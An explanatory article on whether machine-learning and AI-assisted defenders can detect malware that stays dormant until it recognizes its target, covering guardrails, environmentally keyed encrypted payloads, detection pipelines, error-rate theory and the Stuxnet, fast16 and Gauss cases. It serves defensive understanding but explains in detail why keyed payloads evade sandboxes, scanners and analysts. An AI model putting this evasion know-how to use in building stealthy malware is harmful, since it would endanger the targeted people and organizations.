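# Can AI defenders detect malware that recognizes its intended target?

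## What target-recognizing malware is and how defenders look for malware

Malware is software that harms the owner of the computer it runs on, for instance by stealing files, locking them for ransom or damaging machinery. Most malware attacks whatever computer it reaches. Target-recognizing malware stays dormant unless it finds signs of its intended victim, which may be a person, a company or an industrial plant. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is the most famous example.

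Defenders now use machine learning for much of their malware detection. Some models classify files by their contents, and others classify programs by their behavior. More recently, language models have begun to examine suspicious programs with the tools a human analyst would use. All of these detectors need evidence to examine, and a dormant program provides little. The amount depends on how the program hides its harmful part and on the stage of the defense at which a detector examines it.

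### Guardrails and sandbox evasion

The usual vocabulary comes from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* (2019, last revised May 2026) uses "guardrail" for a condition that must hold in a program's environment before the program will act. According to the entry, attackers use guardrails to avoid harming computers they did not mean to attack and to keep their tools from being exposed in places they never meant to enter. The risk of late discovery matters more to defenders. Security companies learn about new malware largely from the computers it has harmed, so a program that harms only one victim gives them few chances to notice it.

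The ATT&CK category covers more than target recognition. Its examples include ransomware that does not run on computers with certain language settings, which excludes a region but does not identify a victim, and programs that check only whether another copy of themselves is already running.

Malware can also stay inactive because it detects signs that it is being analyzed. Defenders run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer where they can watch what a program does. MITRE ATT&CK's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2019) describes malware that checks for such an environment and conceals its core functions if it finds one. A guardrail instead stops malware from running its core functions unless it finds signs of the intended target. Both make malware look inactive in a sandbox, but defenders have to counter them differently. They can counter sandbox evasion by making the sandbox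 resemble an ordinary computer. To get past a guardrail, they would have to make the sandbox resemble the victim's computer, and they usually don't know who the victim is.

### Plain trigger checks and keyed payloads

Some target-recognizing programs carry their harmful code in readable form but first test whether they are on the target, and stop if they are not. This is a plain trigger check, and Stuxnet relied on checks of this kind. An analyst who has the file can read the harmful code, find the test and infer the target from it, or force the program past the test and watch what it does. The work may take weeks if the author has disguised the code well, but the file contains everything the analyst needs.

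To make a keyed payload, the attacker encrypts the harmful code and leaves the key out of the file. On each computer, the program derives a candidate key from features of the machine or its network, and only the target's features yield the right one. On any other computer, the payload stays unreadable. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Guardrails* lists this as a sub-technique called "environmental keying" and warns that it can hamper sandboxes, antivirus products, information sharing among defenders, and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does without its source code). Gauss, an espionage program discovered in 2012, carried such a payload. DeepLocker, a demonstration by IBM researchers, used a neural network to recognize the target and produce the key.

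A payload can be encrypted without being keyed to its target. In *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation*, Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) found that most malware authors who use cryptography ship the decryption routine and the key inside the program. A skilled analyst or a good enough tool can then undo the encryption, however strong the cipher. They also found that schemes that are hard to undo must rely on environmental keying. Forcing such a program past its test achieves nothing, because the answer to the test is also the decryption key, and a wrong answer produces garbage instead of the harmful code.

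### One file's path through a defense

If a target-recognizing program arrives as an e-mail attachment, security products check it with a sequence of techniques. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs this sequence from the public documentation of several vendors. The most precise methods come first, and each later method handles only the files that earlier ones could not classify.

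The defender first checks the attachment against blocklists and signatures. A blocklist holds the digital fingerprints of known malicious files, and a signature describes a pattern of bytes typical of a known malware family. Dormancy does not hide the file's bytes, but it helps keep the file from being recorded as malicious, and a program made for one victim may have no such record. A signature can still catch that program if its author reused parts of older malware.

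Next, a static machine-learning model examines the file without running it. The model turns the file into a long list of numbers describing features such as its size, headers, text and byte statistics, then computes a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. In the largest recent public test of this kind, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (*EMBER2024*, 2025) trained such a model on 2.6 million files and tested it on files that first appeared in the following twelve weeks. It caught 94.48% of the malicious files while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

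Staying dormant doesn't help a program here, because the model doesn't need it to act. If the file has a plain trigger check, the harmful code is in the file and affects the numbers. A keyed payload contributes only scrambled data and a small program that gathers facts about its surroundings and tries to decrypt the data. That combination may look odd, but this is weak evidence of malice because, as Asghar and colleagues point out, makers of harmless software also obfuscate their programs, for example to protect intellectual property.

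The static model is also much less accurate on unfamiliar files. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products had recognized when the files first appeared. On a summary measure that equals 1 when every malicious file scores above every harmless one, their general model fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.572 on these evasive files. Part of the drop occurred because the harder test had about 48 harmless files for every malicious one, while the ordinary test had equal numbers. But the model scored 0.899 on malware from newly emerged families, where the proportion of harmless files was even higher, so the evasive files must themselves have been harder to detect. Nobody sorted them by whether they contained a trigger, so the result concerns evasive malware in general.

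If the score is inconclusive, the defense may run the file in a sandbox. This is called dynamic analysis, and it evaluates a program from its trace, the recorded sequence of actions the program took during one run. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes one case. On October 24, 2017, a user in St. Petersburg downloaded Bad Rabbit, new ransomware disguised as a Flash update. The antivirus program on the computer flagged the file as suspicious and sent it to Microsoft's servers, where a neural network estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. Microsoft required 90% before blocking, to avoid false alarms, so the file ran. Meanwhile, a sandbox recorded the changes the ransomware made to the system. A second network, which combined the file's contents with this behavior, raised the estimate to 90.7%. The service then blocked the file for the tenth customer who encountered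 it, 14 minutes after the first encounter and after nine customers had lost their files.

Bad Rabbit attacked at once. If it had been waiting for one particular victim, the sandbox would have recorded a short, uneventful run, and there would probably have been no gain of nine percentage points. The delay would also have mattered more, because a sandbox verdict that comes too late for the first victim can protect only later victims, and malware with a single target has none. Kaya and colleagues add that products on ordinary computers generally cannot wait for a sandbox run before letting a program start, because users would not accept the delay.

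Sequential defenses also favor quiet files because they treat a file as harmless when they find no evidence against it. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes a research model of such a defense, built from about 2,700 public signatures, two static models and an emulator, which imitates Windows closely enough for a program to run inside it. The chain stops at the first alarm and passes a file as harmless if no stage raises one. It also passes files that crash the analysis, because flagging them drastically increased false alarms. This choice makes sense for a commercial product.

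The attachment now runs on an endpoint, a computer in ordinary use, where monitoring software watches what programs do. Microsoft describes current tools that include one engine that observes sequences of behavior and another that scans the memory of running programs for code that was disguised on disk. If the endpoint belongs to a bystander, there is again little to see. If it belongs to the target, the defender has a better chance than at any earlier stage, because the program has to act and a keyed payload has to decrypt itself before it can run. The memory scanner may then find the decrypted code, which looked like noise at every earlier stage. ATT&CK suggests watching for a burst of system queries followed by decryption and then new code starting up. But Kaya and colleagues note that by this stage the malware is running on a real victim's machine, and the detector has to recognize it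 before the damage is done.

AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives an estimate of how much defenses gain from seeing malware run. In March 2026 the testing laboratory had 20 consumer products scan 10,000 malicious files, then ran whatever each product had missed. Scanning with an internet connection found 96.8% of the files on average, and the share blocked rose to 99.79% after execution. The average product therefore missed about 320 files by scanning but only about 21 in the end, so it stopped more than nine tenths of the remaining malware once it ran. A program that stays dormant does not show the behavior that makes this later detection possible. The laboratory also chose recent and prevalent samples. Malware written for one victim is not prevalent, so the 99.79% figure does not measure how often products stop it.

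The remaining files go to an analyst, who may be a person or, increasingly, a language model that operates analysis tools by itself. Unlike an automatic filter, an analyst can read the code, guess the missing condition and rerun the program with changes. For example, *A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes rules that get an inactive program past its anti-analysis checks. This kind of work can fully succeed against a plain trigger check. If the payload is keyed, the analyst can describe how it is encrypted but needs knowledge of the target to decrypt it. The analyst also receives only files that an earlier stage found suspicious.

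### Error rates and the cost of false alarms

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of malicious programs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless programs it flags. A model gives each file a score, and the detector flags every file that scores at or above a threshold the defender chooses. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector flags fewer harmless programs but misses more malicious ones.

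Neither number tells a defender how far to trust an alarm. That depends also on the base rate, the share of all examined files that are malicious. If the base rate is $b$, the share of alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR stand for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Imagine a company that scans a million files, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% sounds excellent. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags about 10,000 harmless files, so that fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

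Product testers therefore set a much stricter limit on false alarms than on missed malware. To earn the VB100 certificate, a product must detect at least 75% of the malicious files and flag at most 0.05% of the clean ones, or one in 2,000, according to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* calls a false alarm rate of 1%, the level at which researchers usually report their results, "prohibitively high". In the imagined company, a detector that just met the VB100 criteria would raise 75 true alarms and about 500 false ones.

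A single false alarm can do a lot of damage. After an update on April 30, 2026, Microsoft Defender flagged legitimate DigiCert certificates as malware and removed them from some computers. Windows uses these certificates to determine which software and websites to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that some organizations took the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems. Frequent false alarms also gradually wear out the people who check them. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

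The base rate of malware rises along the chain because the early stages clear most of the harmless files. Kaya and colleagues worked with programs that a vendor's earlier stages had failed to classify, about 900 of them malicious and 25,000 harmless. That is roughly one malicious program in 29, compared with one in 10,000 in the imagined company. Defenders can therefore tolerate more false positives, as a share of harmless files, at a late stage than at an early one, although the files that reach a late detector are also the hardest to classify.

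The detection threshold is the main difficulty with target-recognizing malware. Such a program may well look somewhat suspicious, as Bad Rabbit did with a score of 81.6%, but defenders set the threshold high to avoid blocking harmless software. While the malware is dormant, they can't observe the behavior that would push a doubtful score over the threshold. Organizations that face greater threats can lower it. Microsoft noted that a stricter setting, which its customers could choose, might have blocked Bad Rabbit for the first victim on the initial score, but with more false alarms.

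### Flagging, understanding and stopping

A defense might be said to "detect" target-recognizing malware if it flags the file as suspicious, learns what the file is for, or stops it from acting on the target. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018) separates the first two. It uses "detection" for deciding whether a file is malicious and "analysis" for understanding how it works, though it notes that sandboxes have blurred this distinction by doing both.

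A detector can flag any file that differs measurably from harmless software. A model may flag a keyed payload because of its large encrypted block or the reputation of its source, without identifying what the block contains. This approach is limited by how often it also flags harmless files.

To learn the malware's purpose, an analyst must recover the harmful code, and the difficulty depends mostly on the form of the guardrail. Anyone with enough skill and time can recover code protected by a plain trigger check. But if the payload is encrypted with a key derived from features of the target, it can remain unreadable even after every antivirus product has flagged the file, unless the analyst obtains or guesses those features.

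A defender can stop an attack without determining whether a file is malicious. Microsoft observed that Bad Rabbit would not have run on Windows 10 S, because that edition accepted programs only from Microsoft's own store. ATT&CK's advice on guardrails also recommends that defenders try to keep the attacker's tools from running earlier in the attack, and watch for malicious behavior afterwards in case that fails. It advises against trying to block the guardrail itself, because a guardrail may protect bystanders whom the malware would otherwise attack.

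## What theory says about detecting code with an unknown trigger

Theorists have known since the 1980s that nobody can build a perfect malware detector, one that would recognize harmful code even if it stayed dormant. That result covers malware in general and doesn't show how much harder target recognition makes detection. Later work shows this for keyed payloads, where the added difficulty depends far more on what the defender knows about the target than on how good the detector is.

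### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved by contradiction that no procedure can always decide correctly whether a program is a virus, meaning a program that copies itself into other programs. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on itself, infects nothing if the verdict is "virus", and infects other programs if the verdict is "not a virus". The procedure would be wrong in both cases. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, because no algorithm can answer it correctly for every input.

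Observing the program while it runs doesn't remove the difficulty, as Cohen (1987) also concluded in *Computer Viruses*. His 1984 text uses the example of a compiler, a program that turns programmers' text into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does this only when it receives particular input. To predict whether a given run will spread the compiler, a detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, which Cohen had just shown to be undecidable. The compiler is harmless, but it is an early example of a program with a trigger. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur's review of undecidability results in malware analysis lists the detection of trigger-based behavior among them.

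The blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) pairs Cohen's proof with a stronger result, that undetectable viruses exist. These viruses keep rewriting themselves in such a way that no error-free detector can catch all their forms.

These results rule out only a detector that never makes a mistake. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that detecting viruses is not hopeless, even though doing it perfectly is impossible. Cohen observed that a suitable detector can catch any particular virus, but a suitable virus can get past any particular detector. He suggested that defenders watch for events that are rare in normal use, and that they accept some false alarms and some misses in exchange for catching many viruses. Machine-learning detectors involve the same trade-off.

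The difficulty of recognizing programs can also work against malware that looks for a target, because a defender may be able to change the target. Cohen discusses a doctored compiler that recognizes when it is compiling a computer's login program and adds a secret entrance for its author. He suggests that a defender could write a new login program so different from the old one that the compiler would fail to recognize it.

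### Keys made from a program's surroundings

The idea behind keyed payloads came from research on privacy. In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) considered programs that travel between computers on their owner's behalf. For instance, an inventor might want to send a program to search a patent database without revealing the invention to its operators. A smart card can be built to resist inspection, but anyone who runs a piece of software can observe everything in it.

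Riordan and Schneier's answer was environmental keying. Until a program keyed this way reaches the right surroundings, it is "clueless", meaning that even a complete examination of it does not reveal its purpose. They saw that the method could be used maliciously and described a "directed virus" with special instructions keyed to one environment, 14 years before researchers discovered Gauss. They also proposed an intrusion detector for defenders, whose alarm conditions an intruder could not read in advance.

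They assumed that the person examining the program supplies all of its inputs, sees its internal state at every moment and can feed it false information about where it is. When the program is malware, that person is the defender. The defender can try one guessed environment after another until the program unlocks, much as someone with a stolen password file tries likely passwords. A defender who has both the program and its intended environment can learn everything the program hides.

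### Two error rates and their sum

Undecidability results establish only whether an error-free detector can exist, but defenders need to know how many errors to expect. Asghar and colleagues built their 2022 model around that number. The model has a collection of malicious and harmless programs and a detector that classifies each one. The detector can be any program that finishes in a feasible amount of time, and it can read the file, run it or do both. The model therefore covers signature scanners, neural networks and language models with analysis tools.

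Two numbers describe the detector. The first, $\alpha$, is its false-positive rate. The second, $\beta$, is the share of malicious programs it misses, or one minus its true-positive rate. The model judges a detector by the sum $\alpha + \beta$, which has a useful property. Suppose a detector ignores the programs altogether and flags a fixed share $p$ of them at random. It then flags a share $p$ of the harmless programs and misses a share $1-p$ of the malicious ones, so that

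$$\alpha + \beta = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

whatever the value of $p$. The reverse also holds: if a detector's errors add up to 1, a random guesser could match both of its error rates.

| Detector | False positives | Misses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Flags one program in 100 at random | 1% | 99% | 1 |
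| A good detector | 1% | 5% | 0.06 |

If a detector's error rates add up to more than 1, it does worse than guessing, and its owner could improve it by reversing every verdict. The sum for a useful detector is therefore between 0 and 1. A detector with a sum near 1 is little better than guessing, even if one of its error rates is very low.

Asghar and colleagues then let someone disguise all the programs, malicious and harmless, by the same method. The disguise succeeds against a detector if the detector can no longer keep both error rates as low as before. They apply the disguise to both groups to test whether the detector can still tell malicious programs from harmless ones, not just whether it can notice a disguise.

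### Programs that behave the same everywhere

A disguise that leaves a program's behavior unchanged cannot succeed against every detector. To prove this, Asghar and colleagues describe a detector that has already classified the original programs and recorded their outputs on a series of inputs. After the programs are disguised, the detector runs them on the same inputs, matches the outputs to its records and repeats its earlier classifications. Its error rates therefore stay the same, however thoroughly the disguise has scrambled the code.

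The same argument applies to the strongest disguises in cryptography, such as indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique aims to disguise programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs the result came from. But the disguised program still behaves as the original did, and a detector can catch it by that behavior.

This proof shows what is possible in principle, and no security product works this way. Its detector recognizes only programs it has already classified. It also needs a manageable number of inputs that distinguish the malicious programs from the harmless ones.

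A plain trigger check can defeat that second requirement. The program acts like a harmless one on every computer except the target, so a detector that tries inputs blindly may never try the one that triggers the harmful code. But the check and the harmful code are both in the file, and Asghar and colleagues point to automated methods that find such a check and work out which value would satisfy it. These methods can be useful even though undecidability means they cannot work on every program. They fail against a keyed payload because the file does not contain the value that unlocks it, which is a separate problem from undecidability.

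### Why an encrypted payload leaves only guessing

In the model's central result, Asghar and colleagues prove that a detector with no way to obtain the key can do no better than guess about the encrypted content, because anyone with a better detector could use it to break the cipher.

The proof starts from what cryptographers mean by a secure cipher. Suppose a codebreaker chooses two messages of equal length, and someone else encrypts one of them under a secret key. The cipher is secure if the codebreaker cannot tell which message it was noticeably more often than by tossing a coin. Now let the two messages be pieces of program code, one harmless and one malicious. The codebreaker places the encrypted piece in an otherwise harmless program and gives the program to the detector. If the detector flags it, the codebreaker guesses that the malicious piece is inside; if not, the harmless one.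 This guess is right with probability

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \beta}{2}$$

A detector that kept its error rates of 1% and 5% would let the codebreaker be right 97% of the time. Against a secure cipher, the codebreaker can be right no more than about 50% of the time, and the formula gives 50% only when $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

The detector with 1% false positives and 5% misses, tested on 1,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless programs, catches 950 of the malicious ones and raises 1,000 false alarms. If all of the programs then hide the part that distinguishes malicious from harmless behind keys that the defender cannot obtain, and the defender still tolerates only 1,000 false alarms, the detector catches 10 malicious programs, or 1%. To catch 950 again, it would have to flag 95,000 of the harmless ones.

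The argument does not depend on how the detector works. A larger model or more training data would not change the result, and neither would a more skillful AI analyst, unless it had information about the key or could break the cipher.

The proof describes an ideal case, and actual tools can fall short of it. Asghar and colleagues examined one publicly known framework for keyed payloads and found that a detector with records of earlier payloads could recognize those payloads without the key. The ideal case also has a drawback for the attacker, because a payload with a truly random key stays locked even on the target unless someone supplies the key. A usable keyed payload therefore has to take its key from something on the target, which a defender might guess.

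### When a defender can guess the target

How hard the guessing is depends on how many computers would unlock the payload. Suppose that a share $p$ of all computers have the right features, and that a defender tests the program against $k$ computer profiles chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them unlocks the payload is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If one computer in 1,000 would unlock the malware, a defender who tries 1,000 profiles has a 63% chance of unlocking it, and one who tries 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. If only one computer in a billion would unlock it, the chance with 5,000 profiles is about one in 200,000.

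The attacker therefore has to choose between reach and secrecy. A payload that decrypts on many computers will also decrypt for a patient defender, who can then judge it as accurately as unencrypted code. To stay hidden, it has to decrypt on very few computers, which limits how many it can harm. Asghar and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit on disguising malware: in principle, defenders who wait long enough can detect anything that soon runs its harmful part on many machines. Keyed payloads are thus of little use for mass crime such as ordinary ransomware, but they suit espionage and sabotage, where one victim may be worth the effort.

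An attacker who makes each guess slow still faces this choice. The program has to make the same calculation on the target, so the delay slows the attack too, and a defender can test many profiles in parallel. Asghar and colleagues conclude that a delay can multiply the defender's work but cannot stop the defender from finding the answer while the list of possible targets is short. Only a very large number of possible targets can make the search impractical.

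A computer may be able to test every possible value of an identifying feature, even when there are billions. For one kind of feature, Asghar and colleagues estimate roughly 30 billion possible values in the United States alone. At a million values a second, a computer would test them all in a little over eight hours. But a trigger can combine several features, which multiplies the number of possibilities. Researchers tried millions of combinations on the payload of the Gauss malware without success, and as far as Asghar and colleagues knew when they wrote, it was still undeciphered.

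Real defenders, however, can do better than choosing profiles at random. The program usually has to reveal which kinds of features it collects, even though it hides the values it needs. If it targets a group of similar computers, there are far fewer possibilities to try. Where the file was found is another clue. An AI analyst that identifies likely victims from the readable parts of the program or the list of its recipients can therefore help more than one that studies the encrypted block.

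The intended victim is in the best position to detect such malware. An organization that wants to know whether a file threatens it has to test the file only against its own computers, while a security company that finds the file on a bystander's computer has an enormous number of possible targets to consider. If the organization runs the file in a faithful copy of one of its computers, it has both the program and the environment, and Riordan and Schneier expected that anyone with both could learn all the program's secrets. But the copy must include the feature the malware looks for, and the defender may not know what that feature is. Someone must also first find the file suspicious enough to test.

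### Whether AI has weakened the encryption

A defender who cannot guess the target might still read the payload by breaking the cipher, and AI systems became much better at finding weaknesses in cryptography during 2026. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies traced the weaknesses to the underlying mathematics and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026), the US government had not named the algorithms either, and it was not public whether the findings weaken them or break them.

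Public information points to public-key cryptography, in which one key is open to everyone and a matching key stays secret. The companies recommended a faster move to post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the National Security Agency told organizations to inventory their public-key algorithms. A few days later, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relayed a New York Times report that the weakness lies in elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used public-key method.

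Keyed payloads of the kind Asghar and colleagues analyzed use a symmetric cipher, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, and a hash function, which turns data into a short fingerprint that is very hard to reverse. They don't depend on public-key methods. Nothing in the public record suggests that the December findings would make it possible to decrypt such a payload, but outsiders can't rule it out while the details remain secret.

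The closest published result is several months older. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) includes a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the attack works against seven of the ten rounds in AES-128. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) considers the attack no threat to the full cipher and finds it more significant that the model discovered nothing stronger. In his view, symmetric ciphers will hold because their designers remove mathematical structure that attackers could exploit, whereas most public-key methods depend on such structure. Aumasson also expected that language models would not break any established cryptographic scheme, and the December disclosure makes that broader forecast look less safe. His argument about symmetric ciphers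 is separate, and nothing public in the disclosure gives reason to doubt it.

### Flagging everything that hides encrypted code

A defender might flag every program that hides encrypted code, without trying to read the payload. This rule fails in the model because it flags harmless programs as well as malicious ones. That failure can seem to result only from how the model is defined. If harmless software seldom hid encrypted code, the rule would work well in practice, regardless of what the theorem implied.

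Asghar and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,197 files that antivirus companies had labeled as using encryption for disguise and 3,735 other files. They left out ransomware because it uses encryption for a different purpose. The classifier was right on 92.4% of the files held back for testing. They then applied it to 200,000 malicious and 200,000 harmless files from a larger collection. It marked 10.9% of the malicious files and 6.5% of the harmless ones as using encryption for disguise.

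As a malware detector, the rule has a false-positive rate of 6.5% and misses 89.1% of the malware. These two error rates add up to about 0.96, only slightly better than the total of 1 expected from guessing. At a realistic base rate of one malicious file per thousand, a million files would include 1,000 malicious ones. The rule would flag 109 of those and about 65,400 of the 999,000 harmless files, so about one alarm in 600 would be correct.

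The classifier's labels are rough. Asghar and colleagues found that 64% of the 1,000 malicious files it had marked most confidently had a description from at least one antivirus company suggesting encryption or packing, compared with 33% of the files it had marked least confidently. The check was hardly informative for harmless files, because antivirus companies rarely describe files they consider safe, so the true share among them could be well below 6.5%. But it would have to be about 0.011%, or 600 times lower, for even half the alarms to be right.

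A defender might do better to flag only programs that appear to derive a key from the computer they are running on, since most of the marked files probably carry their own keys. Some harmless software also derives keys this way, for example to let only the rightful user run a protected program. Nobody seems to have measured how common the practice is in malware or in harmless software, and Asghar and colleagues list its prevalence in malware among their open questions. If it is very rare in harmless software, the narrower rule could catch keyed payloads with tolerably few false alarms. This would not contradict the theorem, which covers only the case where harmless programs use the same disguise. Asghar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not exclude detectors that exploit such differences in frequency.

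False alarms are also a bigger problem for some defenders than for others. A company that scans a million files cannot investigate 65,000 of them. But an industrial plant receives new software only a few times a year, so its operator could refuse every program that contains code nobody can read and ask the supplier for an explanation.

### Evidence outside the encrypted block

In the proof, the malicious and harmless programs differ only in the encrypted block, and no other clue separates them. This is rarely true of actual attacks. A keyed payload has to reach the victim, perhaps in an e-mail from an unfamiliar sender or through a flaw in other software, and it needs a readable program to carry and start it. Detectors can judge both the delivery and the readable program without the key, so the guessing result limits what they can learn about the payload more strictly than it limits their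 ability to raise an alarm.

Defenders can also observe the program searching for its target. Asghar and colleagues note that dynamic analysis can reveal which features of a computer the program reads. This is weak evidence by itself, because much harmless software also collects information about the computer it runs on.

Finally, in the model, a disguise succeeds if the malware escapes detection until it has run once on its target. The theorem does not cover what happens after the payload has decrypted itself. Theory gives no reason why detection should fail at that stage, but measurements are needed to show how often it succeeds on computers in ordinary use. Investigators may also recover the payload later if the malware has not erased itself and someone has preserved the computer in the state that unlocked it.

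## Known cases and how they were found

Investigators have described a few target-recognizing programs in detail. How much they learned about each depended largely on how much of the attack was in the file. Some attackers put the target's description and the harmful code in the same file, while others left part of the attack on the victim's computer or on their own server.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was discovered because a computer malfunctioned. On June 17, 2010, Sergey Ulasen, who led the antivirus division of VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Minsk, read a report that a customer's computer in Iran kept restarting and that nobody there could stop it (Zetter, 2011). After VirusBlokAda announced its find, the American security company Symantec began its own investigation on July 13, according to its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010).

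Stuxnet's file contained both the sabotage code and the checks that determined whether it ran, so analysts could work out what it was for. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) explains that Stuxnet's final goal was to reprogram industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery, and to hide the changes from the people operating the equipment. It looked for controllers set up like those at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz and left other machinery alone.

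Stuxnet also recorded a time stamp and some information about each computer it infected. *Symantec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilities* (McCaney, 2011) reports that researchers used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organizations in Iran, which were attacked between June 2009 and May 2010. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* adds that the researchers worked from 3,280 samples supplied by antivirus companies, and that every infection led back to one of ten computers. One of the ten seems to have been infected with different versions of Stuxnet in June 2009 and April 2010. Another organization had three initial infections, perhaps because someone had plugged the same USB stick into three computers.

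Stuxnet's target check concealed its attack on centrifuges but not the worm itself. McCaney notes that the worm spread far beyond its first targets. On other computers, the sabotage code stayed dormant, but the worm still installed itself and looked for new computers to infect. Either activity can cause a fault that somebody notices.

Stuxnet went unnoticed for longer than the year between the earliest attack on the five organizations and its discovery. In 2013 researchers identified an early version that someone had submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, so a copy had been in a security collection for more than two years before Ulasen read the report from Iran.

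### fast16, found after two decades

An older sabotage program went unrecognized for far longer. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes malware whose main parts date from 2005 but that no one had publicly analyzed before April 2026. The malware alters certain engineering programs as the computer loads them, so their calculations come out slightly wrong.

An engineer could expose this kind of sabotage by repeating a calculation on another computer, but fast16 could spread through a local network, so the second computer might well produce the same wrong result. It also did not install itself where it found common security products, which kept it off the computers most likely to report it.

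SentinelOne's researchers found it by searching collections of malware from the mid-2000s for the earliest program that contained an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language. Several advanced espionage programs contain one, and the researchers suspected that the most capable attackers tended to build their tools this way. One file looked like an ordinary Windows service but contained Lua and a block of encrypted instructions. It also contained the name "fast16", left over from the build process.

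The name fast16 had already appeared in a document leaked from the US National Security Agency in 2017. The document listed tools that the agency's operators might find on a computer they had hacked, so that they could avoid clashing with other hacking operations. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on".

By then the file was on VirusTotal, a public service that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus engines, or soon would be. It stayed there for nearly a decade. When SentinelOne published its findings, only one engine flagged the file, and with limited confidence. Antivirus companies had little commercial reason to look for it, since its sabotage component cannot run on Windows 7 or later. Still, the engines had years to examine the file, which contained both the harmful code and the key to the encrypted parts.

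fast16 recognizes programs by fragments of their machine code, using 101 rules that contain no product names, so reading the code did not immediately reveal the target. The researchers therefore turned the rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and nearly all the evidence pointed to specialized tools for engineering and physics. The strongest matches came from three simulation packages.

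A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed one of the three programs SentinelOne had named and added another. It also found that fast16 tampers with simulations of high-explosive detonations, almost certainly to sabotage nuclear weapons research. The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026) specifies that these simulations model the compression of uranium, a central step in designing a weapon. After 21 years, the malware's purpose is fairly clear, but its victim is less certain. OODA Loop's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran only as the likely victim.

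### Gauss and the payload nobody has read

Gauss stole information from computers mainly in the Middle East. It began operating around September 2011, and the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered it in mid-2012 because it resembled Flame, another espionage program found shortly before. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections after late May 2012.

Analysts could read most of Gauss and describe how it spied on its victims, but they could not decrypt one payload in the part that spread on USB sticks. The key depends on what is installed on the computer, and the payload appears to be meant for systems that have one particular program. In *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published in August 2012, Kaspersky said that its millions of guesses at the key had failed and asked cryptographers and mathematicians for help. Its researchers could only infer the payload's importance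 from its size, which was large enough to hold a Stuxnet-like attack on industrial equipment, and from the unusual trouble Gauss's developers had taken to protect it.

Some outsiders expected the payload to be decrypted quickly. The cryptographer Matthew Green predicted in *On Gauss* (2012) that someone would decrypt it by exhaustive search on fast graphics processors, or by luck. Later that year Jens Steube, the creator of the password-cracking program Hashcat, released a free tool for cracking it, as Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware* reported.

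The main obstacle was probably knowing what to guess, rather than computing power. A reader of *On Gauss* measured about five milliseconds per guess on an ordinary PC, so one machine could try a million guesses in less than an hour and a half. But there is no complete list of the names people have given to programs and folders, and if the payload was looking for software written for a single organization, that software's name may never have appeared in public.

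As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the decrypted contents of Gauss's payload. Someone may have decrypted it privately, which would have been much easier for anyone who found the intended computer. On the public record, Gauss is the clearest case of malware that defenders found, flagged and largely understood even though its most closely guarded part remained unreadable for 14 years.

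### ShadowHammer and its list of targets

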